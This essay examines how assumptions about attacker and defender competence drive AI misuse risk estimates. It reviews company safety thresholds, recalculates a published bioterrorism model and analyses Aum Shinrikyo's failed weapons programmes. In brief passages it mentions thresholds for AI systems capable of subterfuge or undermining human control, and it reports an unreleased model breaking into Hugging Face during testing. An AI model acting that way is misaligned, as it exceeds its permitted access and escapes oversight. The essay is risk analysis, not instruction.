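# How assumptions about competence shape estimates of AI risk

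## What threat models assume about the competence of the people in them

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what steps, and against what defences. Software engineers write threat models before they ship a product, biosecurity analysts write them about laboratories and terrorists, and AI companies now write them to help decide whether a new AI system is safe to release. The actors in a threat model can be people, groups, states or companies, and some recent threat models include an AI system acting on its own. Some actors are attackers, and others are defenders, whose job is to prevent, detect or contain the harm, such as a public health agency, the owner of a computer network, or the AI company itself.

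Anyone who writes a threat model assumes some level of competence in its actors, often without saying so. The scenario "a terrorist group uses an AI system to make a pathogen" could happen only if the group can follow technical instructions, keep a laboratory running, buy supplies without drawing attention and stay together for the months the work takes. Similarly, "the health agency then detects the outbreak" assumes that the agency's tests work. Two analysts can agree on everything an AI system can do and still reach very different estimates of the risk because they assume different levels of competence in the people involved.

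### Competence, intent and resources

Competence here means the ability to carry out a plan, which takes skill, organisation, persistence and secrecy. It differs from intent (wanting to cause the harm) and from resources such as money and equipment. A wealthy group that wants to kill people may have nobody who can run a laboratory, and nearly everyone with that skill has no wish to kill. Competence is easily confused with resources, probably because money is easier to measure than skill.

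Threat models usually use training as a proxy for competence. A novice has no professional training in the field the attack requires, and an expert does. This leaves out tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people usually learn through practice or from colleagues. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) uses the sociologist Harry Collins's division of tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and communal forms. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so. Somatic knowledge is held in the hands and senses. Communal knowledge belongs to a group that works together, so no single member can take all of it elsewhere.

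Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes whose work Zhang also draws on, places a "sub-expert" between the novice and the expert. A sub-expert has advanced theoretical knowledge and real expertise in a discipline, but no practical experience of weapons development. By this definition, a doctorate in microbiology does not make someone an expert.

An AI system's uplift, meaning how much it raises an actor's chance of success compared with existing tools, depends partly on what the actor already knows. A sub-expert gains little from a system that only explains the textbook. Laboratory trials have begun to test whether AI can also make up for missing tacit knowledge. Even if it can, the attacker still needs operational success, which means completing the steps outside the laboratory or the code, such as acquiring supplies and avoiding detection.

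### Scales for grading an attacker

Zhang's proposal, a master's project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, grades attackers on six attributes. Operational infrastructure has four tiers, and the other attributes have five each. A complete profile consists of one tier for each attribute.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI systems) | Writes prompts in existing interfaces | Makes breakthroughs that redefine what is possible |
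| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery and innovates |
| Organisational capacity | One person, or a cluster of up to four, does every job | An institution of a hundred or more keeps its knowledge when people leave |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities, sustained over time |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $10 million or more |
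| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more |

The first three rows are mostly about competence. Infrastructure and money are resources, and time horizon is partly both, since six months of work takes persistence and money. Zhang deliberately left out intent, because the attributes were chosen by asking which capacities would help an adversary do harm with AI. None of the six attributes measures secrecy, which is more surprising, since a plot fails if the police discover it early, however skilled its chemists are.

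The step from "educated" to "skilled" in the knowledge row deserves particular attention. An educated actor can plan an approach, but a skilled one can also carry it out and troubleshoot alone. Much of what people mean by tacit knowledge is the difference between these two levels.

RAND, an American research organisation, had published a coarser scale in 2024 for a narrower problem, the theft of model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system). In Zhang's summary it has five levels of operational capacity:

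1. amateurs
2. professionals acting on an opportunity
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by leading cyber-capable institutions
5. the highest-priority operations of the very best of those institutions

RAND gives a rough specification for each level. Level 2, for example, is one person proficient in information security with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.

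On RAND's scale, skill, staff, money and time all rise together. That is reasonable for deciding how strong defenses should be, but it leaves no obvious place for an attacker with a lot of money but little skill. Zhang's rows can vary separately, and one of the examples is a small cell of home-grown extremists with little money or infrastructure but a lot of domain knowledge and plenty of time.

### Novices, experts and states in company policies

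The large AI companies publish safety policies built on thresholds. If a capability evaluation (a test of what an AI system can do, not an estimate of the harm that will follow) puts a model above a threshold, the company adds safeguards. Thresholds for misuse usually concern a model's ability to help someone, so they need to specify who is being helped.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it gives a "novice" meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the work without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

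OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, without describing an attacker. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems by itself, or can plan and execute new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. The company repeated that definition in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later in August 2026, it announced a rewrite of the whole framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The existing thresholds still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical in *Path to Astra*.

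Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) describes two kinds of attacker for chemical and biological weapons. For known types of weapon, they are individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, the attacker is a well-resourced team, which a footnote describes as something like a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international universities. A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it lets the team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. This is a very explicit assumption about competence, since Anthropic states what the team has, what expertise it lacks and how rare that expertise is.

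Anthropic's policy mentions states in some versions and not in others. The company added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs" in March 2025, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 mentions "top-tier states" under automated research and development, where Anthropic recommends that developers show that even users backed by such a state will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

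Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm at uplift to "low to medium resourced actors", which describes the actors' resources but not their skill. Google then uses this threshold to decide how well developers should guard the model. It reasons that a moderate security level is enough because the actors who would gain most are unlikely to pose a theft threat at the level of RAND's third tier. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a capable syndicate could steal the weights and leak them to everyone else.

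Google's threshold for cyber attacks doesn't name an actor. In the rationale, Google mentions well-resourced states, then argues against stricter security because automated defence and social adaptation could reduce the effects of a theft. This argument also relies on an assumption about competence, in this case that of defenders.

Anthropic and Google also set thresholds for risks where the AI system itself is the actor. Anthropic asks whether a system with extensive access has "moderate capacity" for autonomous operation and subterfuge, and Google asks whether a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation to undermine human control. Both are concerned about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

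AI developers define attackers' skill levels differently. In Zhang's April 2026 survey of twelve developers' policies, Microsoft gives "STEM education" as its example of a medium-skilled actor, while Anthropic uses much the same education to describe its lowest skill level. Magic, a small AI developer, specifies a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker.

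Evaluators often score a model by whether it succeeds at least once in a set number of tries, and Zhang asks whether five tries or a hundred is the right number. The answer depends on how patient and rich the attacker is, which many policies don't specify. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that company thresholds for cyber risk typically aren't grounded in specific threat models.

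### Why the imagined attacker is so often a strong one

Threat models assume competent attackers partly out of professional habit. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. A century later Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao analysed communication protocols against an attacker who can read, block, alter and forge any message on the network but cannot break the encryption itself. This is sound engineering, because a protocol that withstands the Dolev-Yao attacker also withstands every weaker one, so the designer doesn't need to know how capable the real attackers will be.

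AI companies have partly inherited the assumption that attackers are competent. OpenAI, in wording that Zhang collected, tries to approximate "the high end" of what attackers could draw out of a model, and Meta wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries". This seems a sensible way to find out what a model can do, because a tester who stops early can miss capabilities that a more persistent attacker would find.

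[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "As a way to find out what a model can do, that is sensible, since a tester who gives up early will miss abilities that a more patient attacker would find."]

A risk estimate needs something that worst-case design does not supply. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

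expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from a success. The designer picks the strongest attacker and tries to push P towards zero. How many such attackers exist, how often they try, and how the ordinary ones fare are all outside the exercise. Competence enters mainly through P, which is itself a product of the chances of getting through each step, so a small change in assumed skill can move the result a long way. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their own step-by-step chances do not vary with the tier of the actor.

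The political scientist Robert Jervis argued, in a 1968 article and then in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), that governments tend to see the behaviour of others as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. An observer sees what the other side did but rarely the quarrels, delays and accidents behind it, so coincidences come to look planned. Jervis drew on diplomatic history, which can illustrate such a bias but not measure it, and wrote more about coordination than technical skill. Still, anyone reconstructing a secret programme from outside is in much the same position, and may overestimate how well it is run.

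### Where the attacks go

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, then at Microsoft Research, raised a more direct objection in their 2011 paper "Where Do All the Attacks Go?". Many internet users have weak passwords and careless habits, yet most go unharmed in a given year. That is hard to explain if a determined attacker always finds the weakest link. Florêncio and Herley argue that most online attackers target many people at once, so an attack has to make money on average. In the simplest case, an attack that costs c per target, works on a fraction p of targets and yields g per success is worth running only if p × g is greater than c. Guessing a password from the name of someone's dog may open a few bank accounts, but learning a million dogs' names costs more than those accounts would bring in.

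The obvious reply is that one able attacker can be enough. A state or a terrorist group does not have to break even, and if the harm is an epidemic, one success in a thousand attempts is too many. Zhang makes the familiar argument that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while the defender has to cover every route.

The equations of Anterola and colleagues help to show where each side is right. An attacker can get into a network through either a deceptive message or a software flaw, so more routes make entry easier. But the attack as a whole succeeds only if every required step does, so each extra step helps the defender. "One success is enough" is therefore true of getting in, but much less true of a long operation, where an attacker has to be good at several different things in a row.

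### Two directions of error

If an analyst overrates the attackers, the risk looks larger than it is. The natural check is a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, and Google lists the past frequency of related events among the factors in its assessments. But past attackers mostly worked without capable AI. If lack of skill stopped them, a low base rate is weak evidence about attackers who can get some of that skill from a model.

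An analyst who overrates the defenders will underestimate the risk. This error is easier to miss because the organisation that writes a threat model is often the defender in it. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

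## How competence changes the numbers: a model of epidemics started by lone attackers

In the formula of Anterola and colleagues, competence mainly affects P, the chance that an attack succeeds. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that studies how to govern advanced AI, breaks P down for epidemics started by lone attackers. He wanted to know what a test result from an AI company implies about real-world risk. For example, if a trial finds that an AI system enables an extra 10% of science graduates to build a virus in a laboratory, how much more likely does an epidemic become?

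The attackers in the model are one to five people who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. This definition excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, because more than five of its members worked on weapons. An epidemic here is an outbreak of a contagious disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able actors today, so AI could change their chances a lot.

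He multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths a year = actors × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths per epidemic

Laboratory success is the share of a group who could build a known virus if they had the equipment and the police left them alone. Operational success is the share of those people who would also get through the steps outside the laboratory, including releasing the virus. Intent is the chance that a person puts at least a month of work into such a plan in a given year, and escalation is the chance that a released virus kills 10,000 people. Righetti multiplies these steps together, building on several earlier frameworks, including one that Sandberg and Nelson published in 2020.

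He estimates the first four quantities separately for three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM field ("science graduates"), and everyone else. Most of the PhDs are sub-experts in Ouagrham-Gormley's sense.

### Where the inputs come from

The headcounts have the best data behind them, but even they involve a judgement about skill. About 2,600 people a year earn a relevant biology PhD in the United States. The working-age population includes graduates from 45 years, but Righetti counts them as only 16 years' worth, because universities used to award fewer of these PhDs and older graduates learned different techniques. He then removes people who couldn't afford the equipment, which might cost $10,000 to $100,000, and scales the result up to the world. His best guess is 150,000 PhDs, and he thinks there is a 90% chance that the true number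 is between 40,000 and 400,000.

Several experts told him that it is wrong to model an attacker as having a fixed chance of success. People try again after a failure and learn from it, but they also lose heart or run out of money. So he estimated a persistence curve, which gives the share of people who put one month into such a plan that would continue for a given time. His best guess is that the number halves with every doubling of time, so the share left after t months is about 1/t. About 32% would last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years. The uncertainty is large, with an interval of 2% to 30% at one year.

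As evidence for this curve, Rose Hadshar, who did much of this part of the analysis, read public accounts of 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and judged how long each one lasted. At least 46% lasted three months and at least 23% lasted a year. Of 14 lone-attacker plots since 2001, mostly with explosives, at least 67% lasted three months but only about 7% lasted a year. As a sanity check, Righetti looked at how quickly people give up diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses. The plots could understate how long people persist, because many ended in an arrest and the plotters might otherwise have continued. They could also overstate it, because people who lost interest within weeks were probably never recorded.

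Persistence matters because it determines whom an AI system could help. Righetti gives a stylised example of ten people, eight of whom would give up after one month and two of whom would work for three. If one month gives a 10% chance of success and three months a 50% chance, the expected number of successes is 1.8 (8 × 10% + 2 × 50%). If AI lets people fit three months of attempts into one, all ten have a 50% chance and the expected number rises to five. Most of the gain comes from people who would otherwise have given up.

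The estimate of laboratory success uses the same logic. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, Righetti surveyed 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of building the virus after three months of work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after twelve. If everyone who stops before three months fails, the persistence curve turns those answers into a single rate:

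0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% ≈ 1%

The three weights are the share who stop between three and six months, the share who stop between six and twelve, and the share who continue for at least a year. Righetti's own version of this sum also comes to about 1%, and people who work for a year or more account for 63% of the successes in it. The 1% is therefore an average across would-be attackers, most of whom have almost no chance, and a persistent few who have a real one.

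For PhDs, the methods gave very different estimates. A 2024 study that asked twelve experts about "highly skilled individuals" produced estimates of 55–75%. The survey implied 11%, and a rough calculation from error rates in other skilled work gave 13%. Righetti settled on 20%, with an interval from 5% to 50%. He gives the third group 0.05% but offers little separate evidence for it. When he wrote, he knew of no public study that had measured how well novices perform laboratory work, though laboratory trials have since begun to measure this.

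He had no direct data on operational success either, so he collected comparisons. A database of CBRN plots by terrorists and other violent groups contains 581 attempts to obtain such a weapon, of which 263 succeeded (45%). Individuals succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts (26%), and those who wanted a biological agent succeeded in 10 of 48 (21%). These rates may be too high, because successes are easier to observe than failures, or too low, because ordinary laboratory equipment is easier to buy than many of the substances in the database. In less similar cases, two of 32 known plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured their target, and 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded.

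Operational success depends partly on the competence of defenders, because an attacker doesn't need much skill at hiding if nobody is looking. US authorities, for example, discovered an illegal biological laboratory in Reedley, California, because of a building-code violation, not because they knew what was inside.

Righetti gives PhDs a 65% chance of operational success, partly because they have more plausible reasons for buying supplies. For the other two groups, he raises the figure from 20% to 50% in the text, arguing that anyone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is unusually able. But the table he calculates from lists 26%.

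Intent is the least reliable input. The same table lists 0.3 attempts a year per million PhDs, 0.03 per million science graduates and 0.01 per million other people. But in an appendix, Righetti concludes that about one non-expert in a billion would make a serious attempt in a given year, a rate thirty times lower than the table's figure for science graduates.

Whether an attack escalates into an epidemic depends on the attacker's skill as well as the virus. Righetti assumes a 40% chance that some known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right one and an 80% chance that it then causes one. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20% for all three groups. He assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, based mainly on natural pandemics.

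### The baseline, and a world of PhDs

The first four rows of this table are Righetti's best guesses. The last two rows are new calculations from those guesses that Righetti did not publish.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
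| Chance of an epidemic a year, with 20% escalation | 0.117% | 0.031% | 0.005% |
| The same, if everyone had the PhDs' success rates | 0.117% | 1.56% | 5.2% |

(His summary table lists the operational figures as the share of attackers "caught or otherwise stopped", but they are the share who succeed. It also rounds some of the inputs differently.)

The baseline row adds up to about 0.15% a year, or one epidemic in roughly 650 years, which matches the published result. The PhDs make up fewer than one in a thousand people in the model but account for three quarters of the risk. The last row adds up to about 6.9% a year, roughly 45 times higher, although the people, their intent and the viruses are the same.

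A threat model in which "anyone with an internet connection" could make a pathogen comes close to assuming that 220 million people have the skills of a biology PhD, which nobody believes. The 6.9% total shows roughly how much that assumption raises the estimate. Three quarters of the 6.9% comes from people without a science degree, the group whose numbers have the least evidence behind them. If only the science graduates had the PhDs' success rates, the total would be 1.7%, or eleven times the baseline.

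The model can also be roughly checked against history. Multiplying headcounts by intent gives between two and three serious attempts a year worldwide. At Righetti's success rates, nearly all of them fail unnoticed, and a release happens about once in 130 years. At the PhDs' rates, a release would happen about every three years, yet Righetti's review of the literature found no case of terrorists successfully using a contagious pathogen. This is evidence against assuming both high competence and that much intent, though it doesn't show which of the two is too high. The comparison is also limited because the tools were worse in the past.

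Smaller disagreements about skill also change the estimate. Lowering the PhDs' chance of success in the laboratory from 20% to the survey's 11% reduces the baseline to 0.10%, while raising it to 65%, the middle of the older study's range, increases the baseline to 0.42%.

### What changes when AI helps

Righetti's main scenario starts from two test results. In a randomised trial, an AI system raises the share of science graduates who can build the virus within three months by ten percentage points. AI also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts scores at 7 out of 9, while teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 in a 2023 study. The scenario includes no new safeguards.

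In the model, laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% for science graduates, from 20% to 40% for PhDs, and to 1% for everyone else. Intent doubles in the two less skilled groups because more people might try something that seems likely to work. The number of people who could carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%. The risk grows less than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable people belong to groups with low intent.

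With intent held at its old level, better skills alone raise the risk more than fourfold, to about 0.7% by the simple product. Righetti's simulations show how skill and intent interact. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

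Errors in the estimate of novices' operational success also matter more in the AI scenario. At baseline, raising that estimate from 26% to 50% moves the total only from 0.15% to 0.19%, because so few novices get that far. In the AI scenario, the same change nearly doubles the simple product, from 1.1% to about 2%.

The intervals are wide enough to overlap, at 0.02% to 1.4% a year for the baseline and 0.15% to about 13% for the AI scenario. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) in the baseline to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) in the AI scenario. Simple multiplication gives nearly twice as many deaths in both cases because the published figures are medians from a simulation, and rare runs with enormous death tolls raise an average much more than a median. At the US government's value for a life, the extra 12,000 deaths cost about $100 billion a year, and Righetti argues that this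 meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in early 2025. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% a year for the baseline and 0.6% with AI, or 2,000 and 8,000 expected deaths. The experts differed most from Righetti on how many people AI would make capable, with a median of 350,000, about a third of his figure. One reviewer did not expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker, and another thought the cost of materials would still be an obstacle.

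The broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the reviewers had read Righetti's estimates before giving their own, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. Individual reviewers also disagreed more than the broad agreement suggests, and some of their 90% intervals for the same input did not overlap.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose an attack takes five steps and every attacker has a 50% chance of success at each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose half the attackers have a 90% chance at each step and the other half have 10%. The average chance per step is still 50%, but about 30% of attackers now succeed. Nearly all the successes come from the more competent half, who each have a 59% chance of completing all five steps.

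This happens because each step filters the people who reach the next one. Out of 100 attackers, 45 able ones and five others pass the first step. This group is much more skilled on average, so its chance of passing the second step is 82%, not 50%. By the third step it is 89%. An analyst who uses the original average of 50% for all five steps will underestimate the chance of completing them by a factor of nine. In general, the average of pⁿ is never smaller than the nth power of the average of p, and the gap widens as skill varies more.

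Righetti's three groups capture some of this variation. If you merge them into one population with average skill and average intent, his inputs give an annual risk of about 0.02% instead of 0.15%. The merged figure is about seven times too low because, by his estimates, the people most able to build a virus are also the most likely to try, and averaging removes that link.

Several reviewers of an early draft pointed out that competence also varies within each group. If the graduates who succeed in the laboratory are unusually talented or stubborn, they should also be better than average at buying supplies and avoiding the police. The right calculation is therefore the chance of laboratory success times the chance of operational success *given* laboratory success. Righetti accepts the point but, to keep the model simple, adjusts by judgement instead of adding a correlation. This is the adjustment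 given as 50% in his text and 26% in his table. Anterola and colleagues also define their steps conditionally, which makes the multiplication valid, but they acknowledge neglecting correlation between stages.

People find it hard to make this adjustment in their heads. Righetti warned his reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a forecaster splits an event into many steps, forgets to assume at each step that the earlier ones have already happened, and ends up with a total that is too low. One reviewer still replied that laboratory and operational success were too intertwined to separate.

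The 90/10 example exaggerates the effect, though, because it treats skill as one trait that helps equally with every step. Another reviewer objected that "the person who handles the science may be terrible at operational security issues". If each step needs a different, unrelated talent, the estimate returns to 3%. Luck has the same effect, because passing one step by chance doesn't make an attacker more likely to pass the next. Real attackers are presumably somewhere between these extremes, but there is little data on where.

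AI may also weaken the filter. Someone who builds a virus with an AI system's help has shown less skill and patience than someone who builds one unaided, and might be worse at the steps where AI helps less. Righetti leaves operational success unchanged in the AI scenario because he assumes that better planning advice roughly cancels out the newcomers' lower ability. That may be about right, but it is a guess, and with operational success at 26% or 50%, it affects the total a good deal.

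### Whether to put numbers on terrorism at all

Experts have long disagreed about whether calculations like this belong in the study of terrorism. Engineers developed quantitative risk assessment for machines, whose parts fail at measurable rates. But terrorist attacks are rare, and attackers can change their plans when they see the defences.

The records are also poor. Public sources show about eight incidents in the United States this century involving the poison ricin, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, so a long-run average can be a poor predictor of the next decade.

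It is also hard to find out afterwards who was right. In a 2005 survey, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%, a forecast that no single outcome could confirm or refute. Similar models can produce very different answers. Righetti cites Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who reached contrasting conclusions about nuclear terrorism. A critic could fairly say that such models only turn the analyst's opinions into precise-looking numbers.

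Righetti concedes much of this. He sets out the arguments for and against each estimate, and he has put the model online so readers can enter their own assumptions. His main reply is that AI companies and governments have to decide on safeguards anyway. If they decide without numbers, they still rely on some view of how many people could carry out an attack, but nobody else can see it.

That seems right to me as far as it goes, and the inconsistencies in his own tables illustrate it well. A reader can find the gap between 26% and 50% and work out that it hardly matters at baseline but matters a lot with AI. A reader couldn't do that if given only the sentence "lone attackers are unlikely to succeed".

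The totals may still not be good enough to base regulation on. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a numerical safety threshold, and instead used their framework to identify the missing evidence.

Comparisons between scenarios are more reliable than the totals. Both versions of the baseline calculation use the same values for escalation and deaths per epidemic, so these cancel out, and the factor of 45 would be the same even if Righetti were wrong about both. That factor still depends on the figures for headcount, intent and skill, including the guess that one in 2,000 people without a science degree could build a virus.

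## Aum Shinrikyo and later terrorist attempts at mass-casualty weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that Righetti left out of his model, is the best-documented case of a terrorist group trying to kill large numbers of people with germs and chemicals. Several of the people responsible for its attempts, made between 1990 and 1995, later described them in detail, some while awaiting execution. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) based much of their report, *Aum Shinrikyo*, on interviews with these members. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The head of Aum's biological programme refused to talk to the team, so what is known about that programme comes mostly from his colleagues.

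### What Aum had

Shoko Asahara, a former acupuncturist, founded Aum as a yoga school in 1984. Membership grew from about 1,300 in mid-1987 to about 4,000 by the end of 1989, and the group eventually had tens of thousands of followers, who donated hundreds of millions of dollars. It acquired a Russian military helicopter and two drone aircraft, which its leaders planned to fit with sprayers, according to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*. It also built a chemical plant designed to make thousands of kilograms of the nerve agent sarin a year.

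Aum's senior staff were well educated. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics and worked in research at a steel company, Seiichi Endo had done graduate research on viruses at Kyoto University, and Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor with about a year of hospital experience. They were sub-experts in Ouagrham-Gormley's sense, with no background in weapons. On Zhang's scales, Aum would score near the top for money and time, but its expertise in biology probably never rose above "educated".

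### Five years of attempts

In February 1990, Aum ran 25 candidates for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara received 1,783 votes. He then told his followers that disaster would soon strike the public and ordered his lieutenants to obtain the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin.

Danzig and colleagues write that Aum then produced, on a huge scale, something that didn't work. Members brewed the material by the tonne and sprayed it from trucks at targets including two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Imperial Palace. *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, in The Strategist, notes that the attacks went unnoticed. One member slipped into a tank of the supposed poison and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness.

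Aum set aside biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, then returned to them in 1993 with anthrax. When members released the bacteria over the Kameido district of Tokyo, neighbours complained about the smell and some pets and birds reportedly fell ill, but no people did. According to *The Kameido Anthrax Incident*, the aim was to start an epidemic that would lead to a world war. The public didn't learn what had caused the smell until May 1996.

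Aum's chemical programme went further. Its first sarin target was the leader of a rival religious group, but the sprayer on the van malfunctioned and contaminated its operators (Zanders, 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). On 27 June 1994, members released sarin in Matsumoto, killing seven people. On 20 March 1995, they released it on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500.

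By Danzig and colleagues' count, Aum had used or tried to use biological agents against six targets and chemical agents against eleven before the Tokyo attack. Nakagawa told them that the spraying in 1990 could be called 20 to 40 attacks, one series of attacks, or no attack, since the material wasn't toxic. The number of attempts used to calculate a success rate can therefore vary widely depending on how an analyst defines an attack.

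### Loyalty, rank and secrecy

Danzig and colleagues blame much of the failure on how Aum chose and managed people. Leaders gave each new project to whichever trusted member seemed closest to the subject. This put Endo, a virus researcher, in charge of a programme based on bacteria, where his knowledge seems to have been more conceptual than practical. At the launch of the study's first edition, Danzig said that this work takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", quoted in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Aum had no reliable way to acquire this somatic tacit knowledge.

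Aum couldn't advertise for a bacteriologist, as an ordinary company would have, because a stranger might have gone to the police. Secrecy also made members reluctant to buy equipment, so they built their own pumps and sprayers, which clogged, overheated and caught fire. Late in the chemical programme, Aum did try to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers, but failed.

Aum's hierarchy made these problems worse. Endo held a high position largely because of his religious standing and his fundraising, so his programme continued despite its failures. Tsuchiya, the chemist, had little authority, and the others saw him as a technician. Asahara demanded attacks at short notice, and his deputies set production targets that the staff couldn't meet, which led to accidents and failures. The large sarin plant never produced any sarin, and all of Aum's sarin came from laboratory work.

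Poor testing kept Aum from learning why its biological weapons failed. A chemist can quickly measure the strength and purity of a batch, but biological material is harder to assess and can change in storage. Nakagawa tested the supposed botulinum toxin on two or three thousand mice and saw no toxic effect, but some mice died, which he thought left room for doubt. Endo blamed the sprayers, while others blamed the bacteria. Danzig and colleagues list five possible causes but can't say which mattered. An outside specialist might have settled the argument, but asking one would have broken secrecy.

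### How the police missed the group

In November 1989, members of Aum murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for recruits' families, and his wife and one-year-old son. They left an Aum badge in the home. When the police came to question the sect 16 days later, Asahara was in Germany with some of the killers, and the investigation soon slowed.

The Matsumoto attack took place near the homes of judges in a case against Aum. Hospital doctors recognised the type of poisoning from blood tests, but a police laboratory took six days to identify traces of sarin, according to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024). Even then, the police did little to investigate the sect for months. Danzig and colleagues give reasons including a fragmented police force, little concern about terrorism in Japan at the time and the wide freedom given to religious organisations. Tokyo's government had recognised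 Aum as a religion in August 1989, after its members harassed officials and threatened to sue.

Still, the police disrupted Aum even with the little pressure they applied. When neighbours complained about a smell and officers came to ask questions, Aum stopped spraying and dismantled the equipment. When it expected a search, it hid its chemical production equipment and later took it apart. It rushed its attack on the Tokyo underground because its leaders knew that a large raid was coming. The raids began two days after the attack, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

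A better intelligence service might also have misjudged Aum. Danzig and colleagues point out that someone who knew only about its uranium prospecting would have thought it malicious but basically harmless, while someone who knew only about its chemical work would have seen a skilled organisation close to industrial production. Even with years of hindsight and cooperative insiders, Danzig and colleagues had to revise their own view of the sarin plant between editions.

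### Two readings of the same failure

Aum's failure can be read as evidence that mass-casualty biological attacks are hard to carry out. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the group failed to build a mass-casualty biological weapon despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation. A poorer group with fewer scientists would presumably be even less likely to succeed.

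This inference treats wealth as a substitute for competence. Aum's money paid for tanks, trucks and a factory, but didn't supply the practical skill its biological programme lacked. A small, poorer group with one experienced microbiologist could be more capable than Aum. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and the FBI attributed them to a single US government researcher, who had none of Aum's resources. Danzig and colleagues worry particularly about groups with many experienced biologists or help from a state.

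The other reading is that the police interrupted Aum while it was still learning. Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failures did not dissuade the group. When one sarin truck failed, members designed a better one. They continued despite accidents that injured their own people. Nakagawa believes that Aum would have reached mass production within a few more years. Righetti's persistence curve, meant for lone attackers, implies that fewer than 2% of people would keep going for five years.

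Chance also kept the death toll down. A few months before the Tokyo attack, Aum had destroyed its purer sarin because it feared discovery. If it had kept that sarin, or spread the impure sarin more effectively, many more people might have died. Danzig and colleagues compare living with such groups to playing Russian roulette, with many empty chambers and a few loaded ones.

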